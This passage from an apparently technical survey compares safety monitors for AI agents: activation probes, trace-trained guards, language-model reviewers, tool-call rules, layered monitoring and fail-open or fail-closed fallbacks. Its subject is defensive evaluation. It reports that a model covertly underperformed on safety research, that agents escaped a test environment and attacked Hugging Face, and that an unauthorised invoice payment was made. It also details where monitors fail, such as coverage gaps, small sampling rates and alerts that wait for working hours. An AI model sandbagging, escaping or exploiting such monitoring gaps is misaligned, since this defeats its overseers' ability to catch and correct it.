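Mishra and colleagues then compared detectors on 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful ones looked milder and harmless ones more alarming. They set each detector's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts that the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught. The TF-IDF classifier uses word counts, giving rarer words more weight, and the sentence-embedding classifier uses a vector that a small language model computes for the whole prompt.

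| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

The linear probe at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's decision, but it caught no more than the refusals did, and no more than a sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples without access to the model. Latent Guard's reading just before the reply caught the most, but it did so by following the model's refusal decision. All the activation-based detectors that clearly beat the refusals had a high Π. Llama Guard 3, which has no access to the model's activations, also clearly beat the refusals in 9 of the 15 models.

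Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which missed many refusals that were worded differently. They checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the list had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Better labels would raise the 32% for refusals, which would make the probe at the end of the request look worse and reduce the later reading's advantage.

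The study is less relevant to the production systems because it didn't test probes that pool many tokens, as Anthropic's and Google's do, and it used single prompts, not agent traces. The linear probe also had one real advantage over the sentence-embedding classifier, which was that it ranked harmful requests with a respectable-sounding justification more accurately in all 15 models. Even so, the study gives a strong reason to compare any new probe with the model's own refusals and a low-compute text classifier, not only with other guards.

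Other monitors also tend to catch requests that the model already refuses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared several monitors at thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. A linear probe caught refused requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones.

A probe that detects refusal would be least useful when an agent is willing to act, which is when an operator most needs it. In the invoice run, the agent was willing to pay, so there was no refusal to detect. Refusal is also an unreliable sign that a model won't make a tool call. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a web-retrieval tool and harmful requests that involved using it. Of the calls the models made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn.

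Nawal and colleagues also found an internal direction for written refusal and strengthened it just before the model decided whether to call the tool. Compared with an equally strong change in a random direction, this lowered the rate of tool calls by 71 percentage points in one model and raised it by 12 in another. A probe for refusal may therefore work for one model and be misleading for another, so a developer who wants to predict unsafe calls should train the probe on the calls themselves.

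### Position and format as shortcuts

A probe learns whatever separates its positive and negative training examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong in agent traces. The paper studies probes that use an agent's own activations to flag when it has just read an attacker's instruction in a tool result. In the standard training data, the negative examples are earlier or later moments from the same runs, when the agent has usually just read less text.

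Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only position in the conversation and text lengths. In the standard test, it had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. A probe could therefore get a nearly perfect score without detecting the instruction.

They then made three kinds of harder test cases from AgentDojo. The first kind was the same moment in the same task without the planted instruction. The second contained a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third contained a harmless request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. To train a better probe, they added the first two kinds as matched negatives, meaning safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones in everything except the harm. The table gives the median share of examples that the probes flagged across six open models, both in applications that supplied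 training data and in new ones.

| Test case | Should be flagged | Standard, known apps | Matched, known apps | Standard, new apps | Matched, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no planted instruction | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless request to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Planted instruction in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

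The standard probes partly detected the instruction, since they usually scored the attack higher than the same moment without it, but at the default threshold they flagged almost everything that looked similar. Training on the matched negatives removed most of these false alarms. Part of the improvement in the first row came from a different way of fitting the probe, which on its own lowered the false alarm rate in known applications from 80% to 59%. This change hardly helped with the harmless notices, where the rate stayed at 95% until the new training examples lowered it to 11%.

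In new applications, the improved probe kept its low false alarm rate but caught only 58% of the planted instructions in plain text. TACIT's scores also fell on collections left out of training, possibly for a similar reason. Kale and Vishwanath found that the same training data also helped a filter that reads only text, so their results are as relevant to how to build a training set as to whether to use a probe.

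### Harm or topic?

Comparing probes with classifiers that use only a text's words can test whether the probes detect more than its subject. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) made this comparison on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 across four models, against 0.73 for the best text classifier, a difference that vocabulary alone can't explain.

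The same probes did worse on OR-Bench, whose prompts came from different authors. Their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. When the researchers transferred the probes to distilled versions of the models, which had trained on another model's output, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts. An operator who keeps an old probe after a model update could see a similar rise in false alarms.

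*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) offers stronger support for probing a model's activations. It responds to an earlier critique, which held that classifiers based on n-grams (short runs of characters or words) detect malicious input about as well as probes do. Its own probe instead reads a safety classifier's activations to find that classifier's mistakes. The probe caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, compared with 7% to 56% for n-grams, and led by more than 20 percentage points in all six tests. A developer who already runs an open guard such as Llama Guard could try the same approach, since the guard computes its activations anyway.

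For facts that a trace states outright, a probe may add nothing. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether probes could tell which files an agent had locked. The probes reached 79% balanced accuracy and a word-count classifier reached 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. A short program that replayed the agent's commands identified every lock correctly.

These results suggest that probes detect a mixture of harm and topic, and that the training examples largely determine the proportions. If all the unsafe examples mention weapons and none of the safe ones do, a probe can score well by detecting mentions of weapons. The best evidence that probes can detect more than topic comes from studies that used closely matched pairs of examples, as Jiao and Anderson did with damaged tool schemas.

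None of these studies tests probes on pairs of traces that differ only in what the user permitted. A developer could build such pairs from an agent's own traces by keeping each payment call unchanged and changing the request from "review this invoice" to "review and pay this invoice". A probe that gave both versions the same score would be detecting payments whether or not the user had authorised them.

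## Trace-trained guards, language-model reviewers, rules and layered monitoring

Training examples largely determine what a detector responds to, whether it is an activation probe or a guard that writes a label. Some developers have therefore trained guards on agent traces instead of chats. Others prompt a general-purpose language model to review the trace, or write rules about which tool calls an agent may make. An operator can also run several detectors in sequence, so that those that need more compute read only what the earlier ones pass on.

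### AgentDoG's three-part diagnosis

A single list of hazards can mix causes with effects. For example, "planted instruction" and "privacy leak" may both describe one trace, because a planted instruction can cause a leak. AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent traces, separates where the risk came from (the risk source), what the agent did wrong (the failure mode) and what damage followed (the consequence).

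AgentDoG's developers also built *ATBench*, which uses the same scheme, with 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of consequence. The risk sources fall into four groups: the user's input, observations from the environment, external entities, and faults in the agent's own logic. In the invoice run, the source would be the agent's logic, the failure would be an unauthorised action, and the consequence would be financial. In one *ATBench* trace, a hidden instruction leads an agent to post a summary to Discord, a chat service, without verifying it.

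AgentDoG's training traces came from the same process as those in *ATBench*. A planning model receives a combination of source, failure and consequence, along with some tools, and drafts an outline. Other models write the user's request, the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. The same outline yields both an unsafe trace, in which the agent fails, and a safe one, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. These pairs should discourage a guard from judging a trace by its subject alone. In some traces, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later.

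The table gives results on the 1,000 traces in *ATBench*. The false alarm rates are approximate, since they come from the published precision and recall. The last three columns give the share of unsafe traces for which the detector identified the correct category.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Risk source | Failure mode | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (Qwen3 4B) | 89% | 61% | 71% | 47% | 17% | 41% |
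| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 77% | 34% | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 18% | 75% | 18% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 15% | 4% | 26% | 1% | 10% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 31% | 17% | 42% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 1% | 7% | – | – | – |
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 66% | – | – | – |

AgentDoG flagged about three fifths of the safe traces, and its F1 is only five points above that of a detector that flags everything. Training on traces still helped. AgentDoG had a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with about 55% for Qwen3 4B Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size. The larger general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher, at about 74% and 76%.

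AgentDoG's advantage is in identifying the risk source, failure mode and consequence of an unsafe trace, where it beat every other model in the comparison. Random guessing would get the risk source right about 13% of the time, the failure mode 7% and the consequence 10%. But AgentDoG named the correct failure mode in only one unsafe trace in six, and that is probably what a developer most needs to know to repair an agent.

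The labels may account for some of the errors. Each unsafe trace has one label per question, even when several would fit. When five people audited the whole set, they changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but 165 of the finer labels, in 129 of the 497 unsafe traces (about a quarter). The finer categories are therefore probably hard to tell apart, even for the people and models that produce the labels.

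AgentDoG did much worse on some traces outside its developers' own evaluation. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, its macro-F1 averaged 77.5% on the three collections from that evaluation, including *ATBench*, and 44.7% on the other three (*TraceSafe*, OpenAgentSafety and AgentDojo). On *HINTBench*, where nobody attacks the agent, two other versions of AgentDoG were barely better than chance. A developer with a new agent should expect results closer to these lower figures until tests on the agent's own traces show otherwise.

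SingGuard-NSFA adapts existing guards by adding heads, which are small output layers. Its developers report that the heads raised Llama Guard 3's F1 by 17.6 points on their own benchmark, so the gain needs the same independent check as AgentDoG's results.

### TS-Guard: a verdict before the tool runs

AgentDoG's *ATBench* results are for finished traces. TS-Guard, the guard presented in *ToolSafe*, judges one proposed tool call before it runs. Let aₜ be the proposed action at step t, Hₜ the earlier actions and their results, u the user's request and T the tool descriptions. The guard computes

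yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T),

where yₜ is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The input therefore includes both the request and the call, which is the evidence a guard needs in the invoice run.

TS-Guard writes a short analysis before it answers three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party, and how safe the action is. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a reward for each. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are 1 for a wrong answer to the corresponding question and 0 for a right one, the reward is

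r = 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3.

For each training example, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer judges the request and the attack and gives a safety rating, and its reward is the fraction of these three parts that are correct. Two correct parts earn 0.67, and a correct safety rating alone earns 0.33.

The training set has 2,193 steps and the test set 7,188. The test steps come from AgentHarm (malicious user requests), AgentDojo (instructions planted in tool results) and ASB (planted instructions and harmful tools). The developers trained TS-Guard on three of ASB's subject areas and tested it on the other seven. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, and "controversial" counts as unsafe.

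| Test set | TS-Guard: recall | TS-Guard: false alarms | Llama Guard 3: recall | Llama Guard 3: false alarms | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% | 81% | 18% | 96% | 78% |
| ASB | 94% | 4% | 15% | 8% | 60% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% | 22% | 4% | 100% | 62% |

The differences in results across the test sets match the distinction between harmful content and unsafe tool use. On ASB and AgentDojo, Llama Guard 3 missed about four fifths of the unsafe steps, while TS-Guard caught about nine in ten with few false alarms. On AgentHarm, where the harm is usually clear from the user's words, Llama Guard 3 had the higher balanced accuracy (82% versus 75%) because TS-Guard flagged almost half of the safe steps.

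The AgentDojo result is the strongest evidence for TS-Guard, since no AgentDojo traces were in its training set. But all three test sets contain malicious users, attackers or harmful tools, and two of TS-Guard's three questions concern such threats. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well TS-Guard detects an agent that exceeds its permissions with no malicious person involved.

*ToolSafe* also proposes TS-Flow, which returns TS-Guard's feedback to the agent after a flag so that the agent can choose another action. Some guard systems instead stop the whole run, so the user loses the legitimate task along with the dangerous call. With TS-Flow, the agent in the invoice run could drop the payment and still complete the review. On average, TS-Flow reduced harmful tool calls by 65% and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under attack by about 10%.

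### Language-model reviewers

A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to do the same job without training it. The prompt can include the user's request, the tool schemas, the company's rules and the proposed call, and the model can give a one-sentence reason for its verdict that a person can check. On *HINTBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 82% balanced accuracy, while the guards scored close to 50%.

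In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model reviewer against rules on the traces of coding agents. They compiled 127 incident patterns from their own work with deployed agents, security databases and public incident reports. Language models then wrote pairs of traces for each pattern. In the unsafe trace of each pair, the agent starts misbehaving at a chosen step, for instance by copying secrets to an outside address or giving itself extra permissions.

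The reviewer was GPT-4.1 mini, with a prompt that described the types of violation and gave examples. It judged each action before the agent carried it out. The table covers 108 unsafe and 108 safe traces, written from incidents that the team had not used to develop the detectors. An alarm counts as timely if it comes at the first unsafe step or within the next three. The last column multiplies recall by the share of alarms that were timely.

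| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Timely share of detections | Timely share of all unsafe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model reviewer | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 categories of constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Text patterns, then reviewer | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |

The reviewer did far better than the rules. About 60% of the reviewer's alarms would be correct if 8.1% of traces were unsafe, as in the benchmark's larger test set, but only about 15% would be correct if 1% of traces were unsafe.

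The reviewer's timing was worst on subtle violations. All its detections of destructive actions and attacks through software dependencies were timely, compared with 78% for leaked data and 72% for extra permissions. Each type of violation had only about 18 traces, so these percentages are imprecise.

The same reviewer did much worse on the benchmark's other 1,278 traces, with a recall of 62% and a false alarm rate of 36%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Felicia and colleagues explain that the safe traces in this set came from the templates they had used during development, which made them unusually hard for the reviewer. This may account for the false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the reviewer missed many more unsafe traces. Models wrote all of the traces, so the figures for both sets may not hold for real traces.

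Felicia and colleagues used the larger set to test the prompt:

| Prompt | Recall | False alarm rate | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this step safe?" | 52% | 44% | 0.18 seconds |
| Types of violation and examples | 62% | 36% | 0.32 seconds |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 64% | 35% | 0.89 seconds |

The reviewer did only slightly better than chance when the prompt asked the question without describing the violations. Adding those descriptions helped considerably. Having the reviewer write out its reasoning helped only a little more and nearly tripled the delay. At 0.89 seconds per step, review would add about half a minute to a 33-step run if the agent had to wait for every verdict.

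Giving the reviewer more of the trace didn't help much either. Recall was 58% when it read only the current step, 62% with the five preceding steps and 60% with all of them. But in a long trace, a five-step window can leave out the user's request.

The reviewer cost $0.30 per 1,000 steps. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per 1,000 steps and caught slightly fewer of the unsafe traces (93%), with the same false alarm rate. OpenAI's o4-mini raised false alarms on only 0.9% of the safe traces but caught fewer of the unsafe ones (88%). All three models date from 2025, so the trade-off between them matters more than their individual scores.

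Reviewers can also miss problems that leave little evidence in the text. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which its model GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research, according to an OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

### Rules on tool calls

A rule can check a tool call without interpreting any prose. For the invoice agent, a developer might write:

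```text
if tool == "pay_vendor" and the invoice has no approval on record:
    block the call
```

If the user approves payments by pressing a button, the application can check for a record of that approval in a fraction of a second, using almost no compute. A rule requiring this record would have stopped the payment no matter how politely the agent described it. The rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why it blocked a call.

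The developer has to know in advance that payments need approval. If the company later adds a tool called `settle_account`, the agent could use it to pay the same invoice, and the rule would not apply. The rule also doesn't determine whether "please sort out invoice 4471" authorises a payment, so the developer would have to ask the user for explicit approval or send that case to a reviewer.

Felicia and colleagues instead used rules that look for suspicious text, with 847 patterns from standard security collections. The patterns flagged 86% of the unsafe traces, but also 78% of the safe ones. On average, the first alarm in an unsafe trace came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of the detections were timely, about the same as the 24% expected from alarms at random steps. Much of the apparent recall therefore came from alarms on harmless code, and a system that blocked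 those steps would have stopped legitimate work.

The team's other set of rules had 23 categories of constraint, such as a ban on network connections to unapproved addresses. It missed every case of extra permissions and of misuse of computing resources, two of the six types of violation. Overall, it flagged safe and unsafe traces about equally often.

These results cover only two rule sets. A rule that defines exactly what an agent may access can work much better than a list of alarming phrases. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a restricted environment called a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands. It needs the user's approval for anything else.

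Frequent approval requests create a risk of their own, because frustrated users may switch to a mode with no such restrictions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer requests for the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

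The snapshot measures how much work the design saves, but it doesn't show how much harm the design prevents, how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did damage. For example, `rm -rf output` could run without review if the `output` folder is inside the sandbox, whatever the folder holds.

The same difficulty affects any detector that has to enforce permissions. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says monitoring systems are likely to miss the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. The invoice payment is an example. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora says. If nobody has decided whether the agent may pay invoices, neither a rule nor a reviewer can reliably tell that it has exceeded its authority.

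### What a first layer saves and loses

In the last row of the *StepShield* comparison, text patterns check every step and assign a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is unsafe. They label the step safe if the confidence is 0.40 or less and unsafe if it is 0.80 or more. The remaining 25.8% of steps go to the reviewer.

If each review costs the same, the total cost of review falls by 74.2%. For a million steps, it would fall from $300 to about $77 with GPT-4.1 mini, or from $15,000 to $3,870 with Claude Opus 4. The $223 saved with GPT-4.1 mini is less than the cost of one wrongly paid invoice like Harlow Print's, so a small operator might prefer to have the model review every step.

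The saving also reduced detection, from 103 of the 108 unsafe traces with the reviewer alone to 82 with the combination. False alarms rose from 6 to 48 of the 108 safe traces, because the patterns could trigger a final "unsafe" verdict without the reviewer checking the trace.

A better design would let the cheap layer decide only what the reviewer reads, not what counts as unsafe. This avoids final alarms from the cheap layer, but its misses still limit total recall. Let r₁ be the share of unsafe traces that the cheap layer sends on, and r₂ the share of those that the reviewer flags. Total recall is

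R = r₁ × r₂ ≤ r₁.

With r₁ at 80% and r₂ at 95%, total recall is 76%. Even a perfect reviewer would raise it only to 80%, because a fifth of the unsafe traces never reach the reviewer. Raising r₁ to 95% would bring the total to about 90%.

Multiplying a first layer's recall by a reviewer's published recall can give the wrong total, because r₂ is the reviewer's recall on only the traces it receives. Suppose the first layer catches 80% of unsafe traces, and the reviewer would catch 95% if it read every trace. If the first layer also misses all of the 5% that the reviewer misses, total recall is 80%. If the first layer passes all of that 5% to the reviewer, total recall is 75%. An operator therefore has to test the two layers together.

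Suppose an agent produces 10,000 traces, of which 100 are unsafe. The first layer sends the reviewer 80% of the unsafe traces and 10% of the safe ones. The reviewer flags 95% of the unsafe traces it reads and 5% of the safe ones. In the last column, the reviewer also reads a random 5% of the traces that the first layer did not send on.

| | Reviewer reads everything | Cheap layer, then reviewer | With a random 5% added |
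|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the reviewer reads | 10,000 | 1,070 | about 1,517 |
| Unsafe traces flagged | 95 | 76 | 77 |
| Safe traces flagged | 495 | about 50 | about 72 |
| Precision | 16% | 61% | 52% |

The first layer cuts the reviewer's work by 89% and removes about 445 false alarms, but it also leads to 19 more missed traces. False alarms might fall by less in practice, because the safe traces that the first layer sends to the reviewer are probably also the ones most likely to mislead it.

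The random sample increases the reviewer's work by about 42% and catches only one more unsafe trace on average. It mainly helps the operator estimate how much the first layer misses. Each unsafe trace in a 5% sample represents about 20 among all passed traces. But there is a 38% chance that the reviewer would find none of the 20 missed traces in this sample, so an operator who checked only one batch could easily conclude that the first layer was missing nothing. With ten times as many traces, the reviewer would find about ten misses in the sample, enough for a rough estimate.

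### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system that the company runs on its own agents. The system consists of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a final automated investigation, followed by a human response.

The probes flag as much potentially concerning activity as possible, even if this causes false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. This suits a first layer, because later layers can remove false alarms but can't recover activity they never receive. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. The company is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning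 runs and internal Codex traffic go to the reviewer without going through the probes first.

The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. For workloads that skip the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The agent doesn't have to wait for a verdict before each tool call, so an invoice agent under such a system could have paid Harlow Print before the reviewer read the trace.

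If the reviewer flags something, the investigative agent reads more of the monitored agent's history and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need an immediate response, and for behaviour that researchers should study.

The final layer, which OpenAI uses for sensitive workloads, compares the conversation with network logs, records from the computer systems and earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. No text-level classifier can make this comparison from the trace alone. In the invoice run, the equivalent would be checking the bank's ledger instead of trusting the words "status: completed".

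OpenAI tested its new system on the recorded behaviour from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this test. OpenAI also strengthened the system after the incident, so a good result on that incident is weaker evidence than one on a new incident would be.

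The other result comes from a live training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence that the system works in practice, but one success isn't enough to estimate how many incidents it misses.

A detector also helps only when it is running. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were off during the tests in which the July attack began. The company now monitors all Codex use by its staff and every test and reinforcement learning run of any model that matches or exceeds GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI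 says it has fixed.

Monitoring also depends on staff being available to see alerts. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, but only where the company has turned on paging. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that paging is off for internal Codex traffic and that, outside OpenAI's most advanced training runs, alerts reach people only during working hours. An alert raised on Friday evening might therefore wait until Monday.

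Anthropic also reviews records of its internal agents after they have acted. For some of the traffic, including several security incidents during tests, it checks only a 0.2% sample. An operator with 20 unsafe traces in traffic sampled at this rate would have a 96% chance of reading none of them. A sample that small can help estimate how often common problems occur, but it is almost useless for finding rare ones.

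OpenAI also has to avoid teaching its models to hide misconduct, so when a monitor flags a training example, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in training.

### The approaches compared

The costs for reviewers in the table come from Felicia and colleagues. The other entries summarise the evidence on each approach.

| Approach | What it reads | Cost and delay | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | What the operator needs |
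|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model built for chat | The conversation, usually with a verdict on the last message | One model run, with a verdict in the first token for Llama Guard | Harmful content in a listed category | Plainly worded actions that nobody authorised | A list of categories and a tested threshold |
| Activation probe | A language model's internal activations | Almost free on the agent's own model; a separate model must first read the trace | Harms that resemble its training examples | New kinds of harm and facts outside the trace | Access to activations and labelled examples |
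| Trace-trained guard | The request, earlier steps and tool calls, sometimes with tool schemas | One model run, longer if the guard writes an analysis | Attacks and tool misuse similar to its training traces | Unfamiliar harms; some versions also flag many safe traces | Labelled agent traces and a test on the operator's own agent |
| Language-model reviewer | Whatever the developer puts in the prompt | $0.30 to $15 per 1,000 steps; 0.2 to 0.9 seconds per step for GPT-4.1 mini | Actions that conflict with a request or policy in the prompt | Facts outside the prompt and some subtle violations | A carefully tested prompt and clear permissions |
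| Rules on tool calls | Tool names, arguments and permission records | Almost free and immediate | Every case that a rule defines exactly | Anything that nobody listed | People to write the rules and update them with the tools |
| Layered monitoring | Everything in the first layer, selected traces in later ones | Much cheaper than full review; delay depends on the layers | Harm that the first layer sends on and a later layer recognises | Most of what the first layer passes | Random review of passed traces and a test of the whole system |

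## Fallback probes when the classifier cannot answer

The recall figures for all these approaches apply only when the detector returns a verdict. Sometimes it returns nothing, or something the application can't read. The operator can then let the agent act unchecked, stop it, or replace the classifier with a simpler detector, called a fallback probe.

A fallback probe here is any detector that takes over when the main classifier can't answer, even a list of forbidden commands. An activation probe is a fallback probe only if the operator uses it this way. OpenAI's activation probes screen activity before the reviewer does, whether or not the reviewer is working, so they aren't fallbacks.

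### How a classifier becomes unavailable

Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code lists in unusual detail why the classifier may fail to answer. The classifier's host may be overloaded, limit requests, return an error or take too long, or the connection may fail. These problems usually pass quickly, but others last until someone fixes them. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, a customer's account may lack permission to run the classifier's model, and then every retry fails. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made auto mode deny every action it checked until the token was valid again.

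A team that hosts its own guard can also lack access to the model. Llama Guard 3 is gated on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so a new server can't download the weights unless it uses an account that has been given access.

A slow answer counts as missing if it arrives after the time limit. Khatri and colleagues cite guard delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. LangWatch's gateway sits between an application and a model and can run a guard on the traffic. It waits up to 5 seconds for a verdict on a whole request or response, but only 50 milliseconds for one on a piece of a streamed answer. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Llama Guard 3 8B adds about 500 milliseconds per request on Cloudflare's gateway, which would be too slow for a 50-millisecond limit.

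A trace may also be too long for the classifier. Cloudflare avoids this failure by splitting long content into chunks and checking each one. The guard then always returns a verdict, and no error message appears when the user's request and the agent's payment end up in different chunks.

Malformed output, such as an empty string or a fragment, is easy to mistake for a verdict. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 marks a message as invalid if the output contains the word "unsafe" and as valid otherwise. By that rule, an empty answer counts as safe. A stricter application would accept only the two expected words:

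```text
first line is "safe"      ->  safe
first line is "unsafe"    ->  unsafe
anything else             ->  no verdict
```

Some causes of a missing verdict are more likely to affect unsafe traces than safe ones. Claude Code may send the conversation to a classifier model to judge an action, and a separate safety filter can refuse that request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying doesn't help, since the same text sets off the filter again. Snowflake removes secrets and identities from a session before its detector reads it, and if a final scan still finds sensitive data, the whole session fails. Conversations about dangerous subjects and sessions full of passwords may therefore be especially likely to end without a verdict.

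### Fail open or fail closed

A system fails open if it lets an action through when the detector gives no verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. In the invoice run, failing open would let the agent pay Harlow Print with no review. Failing closed would block that payment, but until the classifier recovered, it would also block every payment a user had requested. Failing closed can also cause damage by stopping an agent halfway through a job, for instance after it takes a website offline for an update and before it puts the site back online.

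Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the classifier returns no verdict, interrupts long runs more because each step is another chance for a missing verdict, just as it is for a false alarm. Real outages come in clusters, so they would probably interrupt fewer runs than independent failures would, but interrupt each affected run more often.

An operator can choose different fallbacks for different actions. In auto mode, Claude Code allows most file reads and most edits in the user's working folder without running the classifier, so an outage doesn't stop them. Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only tasks if retries keep failing and return to the blocked action later. The invoice agent could likewise keep reading invoices during an outage while its payments waited.

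For actions that need a check, Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but gave no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, the user gets an ordinary permission prompt. In an unattended run, the action doesn't happen and the agent continues with other work.

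Asking a person for approval is not a very reliable fallback either. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in its later study, few of the paid testers refused the planted dangerous command.

Claude Code applies a looser rule when a subagent reports back to the agent that delegated the work. If the classifier isn't available to review the work, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This exception is reasonable because the actions have already happened and withholding the report wouldn't undo them.

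Gateways and guard libraries have no common default for when a classifier cannot answer. LangWatch and the gateway in Penserai's *LLM guardrails* refuse the request. The gateway in TrueFoundry's *Guardrails overview* continues after a timeout, server error or network fault, so that the application stays available when the guard is not working. In LiteLLM, a gateway that works with guards from several vendors, the default depends on the guard. The guard in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open, while the one in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* fails closed.

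When the classifier gives no answer, Cloudflare blocks the request if the developer has set any harm category to "block". If the developer has set categories only to "flag", the request goes ahead without evaluation.

Fiddler's guard for LiteLLM has two settings for handling failures, with opposite defaults. If the gateway can't reach Fiddler's service, it blocks the request. If it reaches the service but a check there times out or fails, it lets the request through. A developer who tested the guard only with the network disconnected could wrongly conclude that it always blocks requests when something fails.

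### Choosing a stand-in

A fallback is useful only if it still works during the failure that stopped the main classifier. A probe on the guard's own activations cannot work when the guard is down, because there are no activations to read. It helps only when the guard runs normally but writes an unreadable answer.

| Stand-in | What it needs | When it can take over | When it fails as well |
|---|---|---|---|
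| Keyword or tool rules | Rules written in advance and stored in the application | During any model or network outage, on traces of any length | When the harm is one that nobody listed |
| Smaller guard | Its own weights and hardware | When the main guard is slow or overloaded | When both guards share a host or an access problem |
| Prompted general-purpose model | A tested prompt, the user's permissions and a separate host | When the guard's host is down | When the network is down or the trace is too long for it |
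| Activation probe on the guard | Access to the guard's activations and labelled traces | When only the guard's written answer is unreadable | In nearly every other outage |
| Activation probe on the agent's model | Access to that model's internals and labelled traces | Whenever the agent itself is running | When a new version of the model changes the activations |
| Activation probe on another model | A second host and labelled traces | When the guard's host is down | When its own host fails or the trace is too long |

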